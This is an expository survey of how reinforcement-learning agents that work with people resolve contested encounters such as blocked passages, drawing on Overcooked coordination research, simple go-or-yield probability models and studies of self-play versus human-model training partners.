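# Assertiveness and deference in reinforcement learning agents that work with people

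## What assertiveness and deference mean in a shared task

In research on machines that work alongside people, assertiveness and deference describe what an agent does when it and a person get in each other's way. This problem comes up whether the agent controls a robot or a character in a video game. The agents discussed here learn by reinforcement, which means they try actions, receive a number that scores the result, and adjust their behavior to increase their total score.

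A person carrying a plate enters a one-cell-wide passage from the left while an agent carrying an onion enters from the right, and neither can get past. This is a *contested encounter*, a moment when the agent and the person cannot both carry out their current plans without one giving way. The agent is *assertive* if it keeps coming, so that the person has to wait or back out, and *deferential* if it waits or backs out so that the person can carry on. If both keep advancing, or both retreat and then come in again, the encounter becomes a *stalemate*. While it lasts, they are *blocking* each other, which means that one player's position or action prevents the other from making progress.

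A player's *yield rate* is the share of resolved contested encounters in which that player gave way. If an agent backs out of seven in ten, its yield rate is 70% and its partner's is 30%. The rate excludes stalemates that never end.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* that a learned agent may output only one action per time step, with no plan that a person could read. So "plan" here means what the agent would have done if the partner had not been there. A tester can check this in a simulator by deleting the partner and running the same moment again, but testing in a real corridor takes some guessing.

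Assertiveness and deference here refer to how an agent acts, not to its temperament or tone of voice. For *Autonomy, Social Agency, and the Integration of Human and Robot Environments*, Thomas (2019) built a wheeled robot that meets people at a doorway. When its way is blocked, the robot backs up 15 centimetres and stops. If the person comes forward, it retreats and turns aside; if the person doesn't, it waits a while and then goes. Its assertiveness depends on the length of that wait, which is 2 seconds in the assertive setting and 8 seconds in the other. The 2-second setting would still be the assertive one if the robot also played a recorded apology. The robot used one setting on its outward trip and the other on the way back. Thomas preferred "assertive" to "aggressive", the word for an older system in which robots confronted each other in corridors, because this robot was supposed to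 follow ordinary door manners and still be willing to take its turn.

The Responsibility score in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) also relies on movement alone. It is positive for an agent that moves to avoid a coming collision and negative for one whose movement makes the collision more direct.

An agent can be assertive about one part of a task and deferential about another. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) watched games in a ring-shaped kitchen played by an agent that had trained with a computer model of human players. When the agent carried a plate to collect soup, it took the shorter route even if a person was standing in the way. When it carried onions, it tended to go around the ring in the same direction as the person. They offer this as speculation from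 watching games and did not count how often it happened. Still, it is a good reason to calculate a separate yield rate for each sub-task, since a single rate for that agent would average two opposite behaviours.

### Obeying, handing over a decision, and doing nothing

When an agent obeys an instruction, the instruction determines who goes first. *Safe and Interpretable Multimodal Path Planning for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) contains a prompt in which a model plays a person sharing a space with a robot. The prompt instructs the simulated person to ask the robot to move if it is in the way, and states that the robot should always be the one to change its behaviour in a conflict. A robot that then moves is following an order, which does not show what it would have done unprompted. Thomas found that people can behave differently with and without instructions. Most of the 20 participants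 ignored the robot's right of way in at least one trial, but 85% completed the encounter as intended when the experimenter told them who had priority.

Obedience and deference can even conflict. In *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, person A asks for the scissors, and person B picks up the only pair just before the robot gets there. Blindly obeying A would mean taking the scissors out of B's hand, which counts as a failure, as does waiting indefinitely. The robot passes if it asks, persuades or proposes an order of use, and finishes A's errand once the scissors are free.

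The phrase "learning to defer" can mislead anyone searching this literature, because it refers to a different problem, in which a model makes the decisions it can handle and passes the difficult or risky ones to a human expert (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, *Too Much of the Same*, 2026). *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) builds such a system by training a classifier together with a "rejector", a second function that decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. The user sets the coverage, the share of cases that the model keeps, so at 90% coverage the expert sees about one case in ten.

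The model passes cases to the expert based on how hard they are for it to classify. Pesenti and colleagues tested three methods on chest X-rays, with a rarer class that made up 3.21% of the training data. At 90% coverage, the methods passed between 38% and 48% of that class to the expert. But the model and the expert never get in each other's way. The model defers when it would probably get a case wrong, whereas the agent in the passage may be capable of going first.

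Passivity is harder to tell apart from deference by eye, since a passive agent and a deferential one can both stand still. Only the deferential agent gets on with its work when the way is clear. Carroll and colleagues saw passivity during training. On most layouts, agents that practised from the start with a competent model of a human player never became good at the game and left the model to collect the reward alone. An observer might call these agents accommodating, even though nobody had asked them for anything.

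*Robots that Collaborate* (2026) describes two robots that spread a tablecloth together. When the experimenters briefly paused one robot, the other, which had been trained to respond to its partner, slowed down and waited. It resumed pulling once its partner had recovered.

A robot that stands still does not always give way. If it freezes in a one-cell passage, it has stopped pursuing its own goal but is still blocking the person. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026), a study of robots in emergency evacuations, found that in narrow spaces people preferred a robot that hid out of the way to one that froze, and least liked one that kept to its shortest path.

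### Policies, rewards and partners

A *policy* is an agent's rule for acting: given what the agent observes, it assigns a probability to each available action. The *reward* is the number that the task pays out at each time step. In a *two-player task with shared reward*, both players receive the same number, which depends on the state of the task and on what both of them do. Write $\pi_1$ for the agent's policy and $\pi_2$ for the partner's. The quantity to maximise is the expected total

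$$J(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount that can make later rewards count for less.

*Self-play* trains an agent with copies of itself as partners. It searches for the pair of policies with the highest $J$, and both policies can change. A *best response* is the policy that earns the most reward with one given partner policy, so $\pi_2$ stays fixed and only $\pi_1$ changes. Who gives way then depends on the partner, because the best response is to walk straight into the passage if the partner always backs out and to wait if it never does. In self-play, either habit works if the other policy in the pair has the matching one.

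Nobody can write down $\pi_2$ for a person, so researchers use a *human model*, a policy that stands in for a person during training or testing. They usually make one by *behaviour cloning*, which means recording people doing the task and then using supervised learning to predict the action the person took in each recorded state. Carroll and colleagues collected about 16 games between pairs of people for each kitchen. They divided the games into two sets, cloned a model from each, then trained agents with one model and tested them with the other.

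The clones sometimes got stuck, for instance by walking into each other repeatedly, so a hand-written rule made them take a random action after three or more time steps in the same position. An agent that practises with such a clone therefore learns, in part, how random actions end a stalemate, which may be quite different from how people end one.

Two more terms concern partners who have not trained together. A *convention* is one of several equally workable ways of dividing a task, such as both players walking clockwise. *Zero-shot coordination* means working well with a partner not met in training, without practicing together first. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use the term more narrowly, for cases where designers may agree beforehand on a learning method but not on the strategies it produces. The broader sense applies when a person first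 plays with a finished agent, at least for the first minute or so. After that, the person starts to learn the agent's habits, but an agent with a fixed policy does not learn the person's.

### The Overcooked kitchen

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from one small game. Carroll and colleagues simplified the commercial video game *Overcooked* into a grid on which two chefs make onion soup. Each player has six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay put, or "interact" with whatever the player is facing. Three onions go into a pot, the soup cooks for 20 timesteps, and a player then puts it in a dish and carries it to the serving area. Each delivery earns 20 points for both players. Their test games lasted 400 timesteps, so players who held each other up in a doorway had less time to deliver soup.

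Most of the trouble comes from the movement rule. Wang and colleagues explain that a player cannot step into a cell the other occupies, and that if both try to enter the same empty cell at once, neither moves. Blocked players lose time but don't directly lose points.

Five layouts from the 2019 experiments recur throughout the later work.

| Layout | Kitchen | What the players contest |
|---|---|---|
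| Cramped Room | One small shared room with very little floor | Space: collisions are hard to avoid |
| Coordination Ring | A narrow loop around a counter, with trips between the bottom left and top right corners | Space: clockwise or anticlockwise |
| Counter Circuit | A longer loop around a central counter, over which players can pass onions | Space if both carry onions round; roles if one passes and the other receives |
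| Asymmetric Advantages | Two separate areas with access to the same pots, each area better suited to different jobs | Roles: who fills pots and who delivers |
| Forced Coordination | Two separate areas, neither with everything needed to serve a soup | Roles and timing: what one player hands over, and when |

The kitchens are tiny. Multi-User Gymnasium's *overcooked client side*, the documentation for a browser version, lists Cramped Room as 5 cells by 4 and Asymmetric Advantages as 9 by 5, including the counters. Counters line every side of Cramped Room, which leaves six cells of floor for two people.

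Forced Coordination fits the division between space and roles least well. The players can't collide because a counter separates them, and their sides of the counter determine who supplies ingredients and who cooks. Only the choice of which item to pass next remains open. If the counter is full of onions when the cook needs a dish, work stops just as it would in a collision.

### Why a shared reward does not settle who gives way

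Two players with the same goal can still conflict over who goes first. If both orders through the passage, person first or agent first, take the same number of steps, the soup arrives at the same moment and both players get their 20 points either way. Something other than the reward then has to determine who goes first.

Agents trained through self-play settle arbitrarily on one of several equally good conventions. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that can avoid a collision by swerving left or right. Each training run settles on one side at random, so robots that never crash with their own copies crash half the time when paired with robots from separate runs.

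In a guessing game from Hu and colleagues, two strangers each choose one of ten levers, and each gets 1 point if they choose the same one. Without prior agreement they can only guess, so each scores 0.1 points on average. If one lever is worth only 0.9 points, self-play still trains its pair to pull one of the other nine, because 1 is more than 0.9. But strangers who guess among those nine score only about 0.11 points on average. The 0.9 lever is the only one both can single out, so strangers who choose it score 0.9 every time. In a kitchen, a rule such as "whoever carries soup goes first" could help strangers coordinate in the same way, even if it sometimes wastes a step.

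Agents can also coordinate by choosing at random. Treutlein and colleagues mention an older method by Craig Boutilier in which agents randomise between equally good actions until their choices happen to match. If both players in the passage toss a coin at every step to decide whether to advance or retreat, each try has an even chance of success, and they need two tries on average. This takes two programs little time, but a person does not choose by tossing coins and may well take the agent's first move as a sign of what it has decided.

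Even when one division of labour is clearly best, the shared reward may not determine what the agent should do, because the person may not follow the best plan. Carroll and colleagues describe a moment in Asymmetric Advantages when one soup is ready and another pot still needs onions. In the best plan, the person adds an onion while the agent delivers the soup. But the person is near the dishes and seems about to fetch one and deliver the soup instead. An agent whose policy fits only an optimal partner keeps heading for its own dishes, so both players try to deliver the same soup and the other pot stays unfilled.

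The score also doesn't show who waited. A team earns 20 points for a soup whether the person backed out of the passage every time or never did. With a suitably matched partner, an agent with a yield rate of 0% can earn as much as one with a yield rate of 100%, so training on the shared reward doesn't favor either.

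## Finding where stalemates and blocking can occur

A designer can find most of a task's contested encounters on paper, before training anything. The first step is to list the jobs in the task, which in the onion-soup kitchen are filling the pot, fetching a dish, plating the soup and delivering it. For each job, the designer then writes down the cells a player has to stand on or cross, the tools the job ties up, and the role it leaves for the partner. Anything both players could need at the same moment is a possible conflict.

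*MEAL* (2025), a benchmark that generates Overcooked kitchens at random, runs ten checks on each new kitchen before training starts. Six of them rely on a search that spreads across the floor from each player's starting cell and records which stations it touches. The search treats the other player's cell as open floor, so a kitchen can pass all ten checks and still have a spot where one player can block the other. A program can find those spots by placing the partner on each floor cell in turn, treating that cell as a wall, and searching again. If the agent can no longer reach a pot, the dishes or the serving area, the partner can block it from that cell.

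Then ask two questions about each item on the list: what happens if both players insist, and what happens if both yield?

| Contested item | If both insist | If both yield |
|---|---|---|
| A one-cell passage | Neither gets through | Both stand outside an empty passage |
| The only cell next to a pot | One player stays there and the other waits with an onion | The pot stays unfilled |
| A finished soup | Both fetch dishes, and one dish is useless | The soup sits in the pot |
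| The job of filling pots | Both carry onions and nobody has a dish | Both carry dishes and nothing cooks |
| Free counter space | The counter fills up and neither can put anything down | Neither hands anything over |

An item can produce a stalemate if the players end up where they started, with no reason to act differently next time.

It also helps to note which agent has room to back out. In one example in *MEAL*, an agent carrying an onion can't reach a pot because its partner is standing in the corner next to it and has nowhere to go. Only the agent with the onion can end the encounter, however deferential its partner is.

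### Five ways to get stuck

Head-on blocking happens when both players keep moving into the same space, like the person with the plate and the agent with the onion in the one-cell passage. Carroll and colleagues describe their self-play agents as "headstrong" in Coordination Ring. For any given part of the task, these agents usually expect traffic to go one way round, and they keep colliding with a person coming the other way until the person gives way. In Cramped Room, the same agents carry soup away from the pot by going right and then down, even if a person is standing in the top right corner. Going down first would take one extra action. *CooT* (2025) trained agents to adapt to a partner during play, and several people who played with agents in its ring-shaped kitchen also wrote that an agent blocked their way. Their comments don't show whether the person or the agent was being stubborn.

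Two players can also wait for each other, each stopping at its own end of the passage to let the other through. The passage stays empty, and they deliver no more soup than if they had collided. *MEAL* describes a related problem in which two agents stand around one pot until it finishes cooking, although either could collect a finished soup from a second pot. It reports repeated cases of this and of head-on deadlocks, but does not count either.

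Sidestepping fails when both players step into the same lane. Suppose they meet in an aisle two cells wide, both in the upper lane. Both move to the lower lane, meet again, and both move back up. *Modeling the formation of social conventions from embodied real-time interactions* (Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues, 2020) describes a driving version called Choosing Sides, in which two drivers on a narrow road crash unless both turn to their own left or both to their own right. A tester who searches the recordings for players standing still will miss this stalemate in the aisle, because both players move at every step.

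Sometimes only one player is stuck, waiting for the other to contribute. In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, Carroll and colleagues found that self-play agents used only the top pot, whereas people used both. The agent would wait for the person to deliver a soup from the top pot while the person was busy filling the bottom one. Such waiting can stop the work altogether when every soup depends on a hand-off. *MEAL* compared ordinary kitchens with ones where neither agent could cook alone. The separation barely changed the soup-delivery score in the smallest kitchens (1.61 to 1.59). In the largest, the score fell from 1.13 to 0.82, and recordings showed more kitchens in which the agents never found a working hand-off.

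An agent whose policy has failed can look as if it is waiting. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that when a person leaves plates on several counters in Cramped Room, the trained agents may stand in a corner and do nothing, although they could still carry out every step of the recipe themselves. One way to tell the difference is to supply whatever the agent seems to be waiting for. If it then continues the task, it was waiting for its partner.

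The last failure occurs when both players have their hands full. A player can hold only one thing at a time, so if both are holding onions when the pot is full, neither can fetch a dish. One of them could put an onion on a counter, which takes an action or two, but there may be no free counter, or the agent may not have learned to use one. The agents in *OvercookedV2* sometimes put an onion down and picked it up again repeatedly. Carroll and colleagues also built planning agents, and to save computation they left counters out of the high-level actions these agents could choose. That mattered little in the two layouts where they tested them, but in a kitchen with this problem, such an agent would have no way to put down its onion.

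### How much time an encounter wastes

A simple model gives a feel for the cost. At each step of a contested encounter, the agent goes with probability $p$ and the person goes with probability $q$, independently of each other. The encounter ends when exactly one of them goes. The chance of that at any step is

$$r = p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

where the first term covers the agent going while the person yields, and the second covers the reverse. If each try succeeds with probability $r$, it takes $1/r$ tries on average. The successful try isn't wasted, so the expected number of wasted steps is $1/r - 1$.

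| Agent goes ($p$) | Person goes ($q$) | Chance of ending per step ($r$) | Wasted steps | Agent's yield rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 4.56 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 4.56 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 | 0% |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 75% |

Two pushy players waste exactly as much time as two polite ones. Twenty encounters at 4.56 steps each would take 91 steps of a 400-step game, compared with about 4 steps in total for the pair in which one usually goes and the other usually yields. Some encounters last much longer than average, and with $r = 0.18$, about 14% are still unresolved after ten steps. The two slowest pairs in the table have perfectly even yield rates, so a 50% yield rate doesn't show that a pair coordinates well.

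If the agent always goes, the result depends only on the person, because $r$ is then $1-q$. A person who goes three times in four wastes 3 steps per encounter with this agent, and one who goes nine times in ten wastes 9. Always yielding isn't safe either, because it also wastes 9 steps with a hesitant person who goes only one time in ten.

If the agent knows $q$, it should always yield when $q$ is above a half and always go when it is below. An agent that doesn't know $q$ can toss a coin. With $p = 0.5$, $r$ is 0.5 whatever $q$ is, so the expected waste is always one step. This can beat a fixed habit. If half of the agent's partners go with probability 0.25 and the other half with probability 0.75, an agent that always goes wastes 0.33 steps with the first group and 3 with the second, an average of 1.67.

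The formula also applies to sidestepping if $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of changing lanes, since the players get past each other when exactly one of them changes. Fully predictable players can get stuck forever, because $r$ is zero if both always go or both always yield. In their planning experiments, Carroll and colleagues made every player choose its actions deterministically, and the pairs often got stuck in loops that lasted for the rest of the game.

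### What the model leaves out

The players in the model have no memory, but knowing what happened last time can eliminate wasted steps. Two players who strictly take turns each go half the time, so the model would set $p = q = 0.5$ and predict one wasted step per encounter, but they waste none. *How individuals learn to take turns*, a study of two people repeatedly choosing between routes, reports that coordinated alternation requires almost deterministic behaviour, which independent random choices don't produce.

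The players also choose without seeing each other's moves, whereas people watch each other. In *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, Hawkins and Goldstone (2016) had 284 pairs of people play Battle of the Exes. Each player steers towards one of two targets, one worth more than the other, and neither gets paid if they end up at the same one. Some pairs had to commit to a target at the start of each round. Others saw each other move and could change course. The pairs who could change course earned 84% of the available money, compared with about 70% for the others, because they ended up at the same target less often.

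A kitchen agent can also signal its next actions. Wang and colleagues tested this with 87 participants, some of whom saw a prediction of the agent's next three actions on the screen. The predictions raised scores in four of five layouts. In the fifth, most teams divided the work in a way that kept their routes apart, so there was little blocking for the predictions to prevent. This is some evidence that a designer should look at the map of shared cells before adding signals to an agent.

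People learn over repeated encounters, and how they learn depends on the stakes. Hawkins and Goldstone recorded the "peel-off time", the share of a round that passes before one player turns away from the better target. When the targets paid 1 and 4 cents, players held out longer in the early rounds than when they paid 1 and 2 cents, but conceded sooner in later rounds, having settled on a pattern. In the model, $p$ and $q$ stay fixed across encounters.

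The model also counts one wasted step whether both players advance or both hold back, regardless of who loses the time. This is about right for Overcooked, but in a real corridor a robot that walks into someone does more harm than one that pauses.

### When each player wants the other to yield

With a shared reward, neither player gains by being the one who goes first. In the game of Chicken, by contrast, two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. Here are the two games side by side, with illustrative payoffs and the agent's listed first.

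| Outcome | Shared reward | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes, person yields | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Agent yields, person goes | 1, 1 | 1, 4 |
| Both yield | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Both go | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In Chicken, a stubborn player does better if the other player will give in. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* pairs a general-purpose learning program with opponents that yield only after the program has insisted several times in a row. The program learned to dominate an opponent that held out for two rounds, but it let one that held out for three dominate it. Yet with the payoffs in the table, two players who took turns would average 2.5 each, more than if both always yielded.

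An agent trained on a shared reward has no selfish motive to hold its ground. If it refuses to back out of a passage, that is probably because its training partners always backed out. But the person it blocks can't tell this from selfishness, and may care about more than the team's score. If they dislike waiting, for example, they are to some extent playing Chicken, even if the agent isn't.

Training can also introduce competition deliberately. *MEAL* compared agents that shared all rewards with agents rewarded only for their own actions. The shared-reward agents scored slightly higher, 0.90 against 0.84, but the margins of error overlap. In some kitchens, individual rewards led agents to use separate onion piles and pots, which was more efficient. In others, competition kept them from settling on any stable arrangement.

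### Turn-taking and lasting ties among independent learners

*Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners* (Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla, 2020) studies two agents with conflicting interests that learn while playing Battle of the Exes. Each player wants the other to concede the better of two targets, but unlike in Chicken, they get nothing if they both go for the lesser one. The agents learned separately using Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will bring in each situation. They knew only the result of the previous round and, in the version where they could change course, both players' positions.

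A pair could settle into one agent always getting the better target, or into taking turns. The researchers wanted to know whether a dislike of falling behind would favour turn-taking. They replaced agent $i$'s reward $r_i$ with

$$U_i = r_i - \alpha \max(0, R_j - R_i)$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the sums of each agent's last two rewards, and $\alpha$ sets how much it hurts to have earned less than the other. The researchers called this loss aversion.

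Suppose the targets give rewards of 4 and 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. An agent that always concedes gets 1 per round, but its last two rewards add up to 2 and its partner's to 8. Its penalty is 3, so the round is worth $-2$ to it. A long run of ties is worth 0, so the conceding agent has a reason to start contesting the better target, and domination is no longer stable. If the two take turns, each gets 5 over two rounds and neither is penalized.

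In simulations with 100 pairs and 10,000 rounds per pair, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.5 made turn-taking appear sooner, both when agents had to commit at the start and when they could change course. Without loss aversion, agents that had to commit could still learn to take turns, but only with certain learning settings and more than 100,000 rounds, compared with about 25 rounds for people.

Without loss aversion, the agents that could change course developed a version of the sidestepping problem. They learned to put off the decision by switching direction endlessly, and rounds became so long that the researchers had to impose a time limit. Both agents got zero when time ran out, and the researchers said they weren't sure what effect this had. Loss-averse agents did not develop this problem. Some loss-averse pairs could still end up tying forever, but this may only mean that they needed more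 rounds to learn.

This is an early result from a short paper, and its measure of turn-taking is weak. The fairness score divides the number of times the less successful agent got the better target by the number of times the other agent did. If neither ever got it, the researchers set the score to 1 to avoid dividing by zero. A pair that ties in every round therefore gets the same perfect score as a pair that takes turns, so a high average doesn't rule out lasting ties.

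Sánchez-Fibla later worked on better measures. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) studied Q-learners in a game much like the go-or-yield model. Each agent moves towards a single prize or stays put, and only an agent that arrives alone gets the full reward. They scored turn-taking by the order in which agents won. On one measure, pairs with no memory of the previous round did 20% worse than players acting at random, and groups of ten did 92% worse, while the usual measure of reward fairness often exceeded 0.9.

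That doesn't refute the loss-aversion result, because the agents in the later study had no loss aversion and pairs trained for only 1,000 rounds, a hundredth of what the earlier paper described as necessary without loss aversion. But it means anyone repeating the experiment should compare the agents with random players and count ties separately.

Freire and colleagues took another approach to the same game, giving each agent a built-in reflex that steers it away from the other player and a learning layer that can override some of its reflexes. These agents matched people's efficiency and fairness. A kitchen agent could have a similar reflex for passages, although two players who both step aside can still move the same way.

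## Training with copies of the agent or with a model of people

Once a designer knows where two players can block each other, they must choose a partner for the agent to train with. The two simplest choices are a copy of the agent and a policy trained to imitate recordings of people. Each partner has its own pattern of giving way, and the agent learns whatever behaviour earns reward with that pattern.

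### How self-play settles on one convention

Put two copies of an untrained agent in a ring-shaped kitchen. Each goes clockwise with probability $p$, and $p$ is the same for both because they are copies. Score a meeting as 1 if they are going the same way round and 0 if they collide. A copy that goes clockwise then scores $p$ on average, and one that goes anticlockwise scores $1-p$, so the advantage of going clockwise is

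$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

At $p = 0.5$ neither direction is better, but each round of training uses a limited number of games, so $p$ soon drifts slightly to one side by chance. At $p = 0.52$, clockwise has an advantage of 0.04, so the next update makes both copies slightly more likely to go clockwise. This increases the advantage, which reaches 0.8 at $p = 0.9$. Another training run might drift to 0.48 first and end up going anticlockwise, with an equally good score.

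When $p$ reaches 0.99, the copies go opposite ways in only about 2% of meetings, and eventually in none. After that, training no longer corrects what the agent does in a head-on collision, so its behaviour there is a by-product of what it learned in other situations.

Two copies with the same policy can't both go first through a one-cell passage, so the convention has to depend on something that differs between them, such as which end they came from or what they are carrying. Carroll and colleagues trained a network that received the full state of the kitchen, so it could learn a rule like "whoever comes from the left goes first". An agent with this rule would seem deferential to a person coming from the left and stubborn to a person coming from the right.

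Self-play had already produced programs that beat experts at Go and StarCraft. Carroll and colleagues use two small games to explain why this success may not carry over to shared tasks. In the competitive game, the agent assumes a perfect opponent and expects 3 points, but gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the shared-reward game, the agent picks the branch that gives 8 points with a perfect partner, but gets only 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

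*OvercookedV2* measured how much worse agents perform when their partner doesn't follow the same convention, by training ten agents separately in each kitchen and pairing them with each other. It then repeated the experiment with agents that had started their practice games from a wider range of situations.

| Layout | With own copy | With agents from other runs | With agents from other runs, after varied starts |
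|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

The researchers created the varied starts by letting mismatched pairs play, saving every tenth state, and beginning later self-play games from those states. The agents still practised only with their own copies, so they could not agree on a convention with agents from another run. Since most of the lost points came back, *OvercookedV2* concludes that the agents had failed mainly because they met unfamiliar situations, not because their conventions were incompatible.

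That seems right for Forced Coordination, where the gap almost disappeared. It is less convincing for Coordination Ring, the kitchen where two directions of travel most obviously conflict. The agents with varied starts scored 269 there with their own copies and 71 points less with separately trained partners. The experiment also involved no people. Separately trained agents work well together in Cramped Room, but they may all have learned the same route, which a person could block.

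### What a cloned policy copies

Behaviour cloning treats predicting a person's action as a classification problem. Training penalises the clone for giving a low probability to the action the person took, and the penalty is smallest when the clone's probabilities match the frequencies in the recordings. If people who met someone in a passage stepped back three times in ten, a well-fitted clone steps back with probability 0.3.

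*Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) reports that 58% of people's actions in these recordings were "do nothing", and suggests that the game ran too fast for them to react. The recordings don't show whether a player who stood still was letting the partner past or looking for the right key. The clone stands still in both cases, so an agent that trains with it has a partner that holds back more often than people intend to.

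Carroll and colleagues' clones also had no memory. They received 64 numbers describing the current moment, including the relative positions of the other player and the nearest onion, dish and pot, and which way the clone was facing. None recorded how long the clone had been standing there, which can make it repeat itself. Suppose the agent is blocking a clone that assigns a probability of 0.95 to walking forward. The move fails and nothing in the kitchen changes, so the clone receives the same 64 numbers and again assigns 0.95 to walking forward. It takes 20 steps on average to try anything else.

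Freezing begins when the clone gets into a situation that no recorded player was in, perhaps by carrying an onion into a corner where nobody ever took one. Small errors make this hard to avoid. If a clone has a 1% chance of straying from the recorded situations at each step, its chance of finishing a 400-step game without straying is $0.99^{400}$, or about 2%. Once it strays, it has no recorded example of what to do next. It is likely to wait, because waiting is the most common action overall. Waiting often leaves the kitchen unchanged, so the clone is likely to wait again.

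Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, tested clones in situations where the right response was obvious to a person, such as when a finished soup had been left on a counter. The best clones for four kitchens passed 21% of the tests involving unusual states. A hand-built human model passed 81%. It listed the available tasks and planned a route to one of them, so it did not need a recording of a similar situation.

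### The 2019 comparison

Carroll and colleagues were the first to test both kinds of training partner in this kitchen, first with simulated people and then with real ones. They recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and recorded games of about 1,200 timesteps. After removing incomplete and very low-scoring games, they had 12 to 17 games for each layout.

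They trained five clones on each half of the games and picked one from each half by hand. One is the training clone, and the other, kept for testing, is the *held-out proxy*. They chose a proxy that scored slightly higher than the training clone because they expected real people to play better than their clones. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, both clones played much worse than people.

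The agent trained with a clone used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and treated the clone's moves as part of the environment. In four of the five layouts, it began in self-play to avoid the passivity described earlier, and the share of self-play then fell gradually to zero. In Coordination Ring, the share fell between 2 million and 6 million timesteps, so the agent had probably already learned a self-play convention that it then had to unlearn with the clone.

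The researchers compared it with an agent trained only by self-play and another that used population-based training, in which three agents practised with each other and an altered copy of the best one periodically replaced the worst. They also paired the proxy with the training clone and with a "gold standard" agent that had trained with the proxy.

The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well when paired with agents like themselves. When paired with the proxy, they struggled to match the score of the clone, which had learned only by imitation. The agent trained with the clone did better than both and came closer to the gold standard. The remaining gap reflects the differences between two clones of similar people playing the same game, and a clone and a real person presumably differ more.

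#### The study with 60 people

The researchers then recruited 60 people aged 20 to 59, again through Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five layouts, in the same order, with only one of the three trained agents. The agent trained with the clone scored highest in three layouts and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. In some layouts it also scored significantly higher with a person than two people did together.

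The type of agent had a significant effect in an analysis of variance, which tests whether average scores differ between groups (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). After correction for multiple comparisons, the agent trained with the clone beat both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01).

These figures leave out 41 games. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early. In many others, people had been told that their partner was an AI and seemed to be testing it, such as by getting in its way. When the researchers included these games, the advantage over the self-play agent fell just short of significance (p = .06), but the advantage over the population-trained agent remained (p < .01). They report the overall effect as F(2,250) = 4.10, p < .01, although that F value corresponds to a p of about .02.

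Excluding those games makes sense for measuring how well a team cooks. But it also removed some of the best evidence on how each agent handles contested encounters, because a person creates such an encounter by deliberately standing in the agent's way.

The differences were smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues guess that this was because people learned to handle the self-play agents, which the proxy couldn't do. The study used an earlier version of the agents, trained with slightly different settings, and the researchers didn't repeat it after improving the agents.

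The study measured soup deliveries and didn't count how often the agent or the person gave way. Its only evidence on this is the speculative observations already described. For example, self-play agents in Coordination Ring collided with people until the person gave way, while the agent trained with the clone led when carrying a plate and followed when carrying onions.

#### Human habits or just noise?

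Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that the clone was a better partner simply because it was erratic. An agent that practises with an unpredictable partner encounters more situations in the kitchen, whether or not the partner resembles a person. But population-based training should also have produced a more robust agent, and that agent had the same problems. Their planning agents could work out a plan from any state, yet they also did much worse with the proxy than with themselves.

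Neither argument is conclusive. A population of three agents that practise together offers little variety, and the planners failed partly because they expected their partner to move at full speed. *OvercookedV2* makes the alternative more plausible, since its agents improved greatly without human data. Deciding between the two would require testing agents trained with varied starts and agents trained with models of people on the same group of people.

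Which explanation is right matters less for assertiveness. Training from varied starts can teach an agent to keep working after a head-on collision, but not how often people step back, because its partner is still a copy of itself.

### When a best response insists

Suppose the agent meets its partner in a passage and can either keep pushing forward or take a detour that costs $d$ extra steps. At each step the partner yields with probability $y$. As in the earlier model of wasted time, an agent that insists loses $1/y - 1$ steps on average. Insisting is better when

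$$\frac{1}{y} - 1 < d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad y > \frac{1}{1+d}$$

If the detour adds 4 steps, the threshold is $1/5$, or 0.2. With a clone that yields with probability 0.3, which is above the threshold, the agent loses 2.33 steps on average by insisting and 4 by going round, so it learns to insist. If it then meets a real person who yields with probability 0.1, it loses 9 steps on average per encounter by insisting, when it would have lost only 4 by going round. The person is also blocked for those 9 steps.

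The agent also won't give up partway through. The clone's $y$ is the same at every step, so if insisting was the best choice at first, it is still the best choice after 50 failed tries. One alternative is to insist for four steps and then take the detour.

| Agent's habit | Steps lost with the clone ($y = 0.3$) | Steps lost with a stubborn person ($y = 0.1$) | Steps lost with a person who never yields |
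|---|---|---|---|
| Always insists | 2.33 | 9 | No limit |
| Detours at once | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Insists for 4 steps, then detours | 2.73 | 5.72 | 8 |

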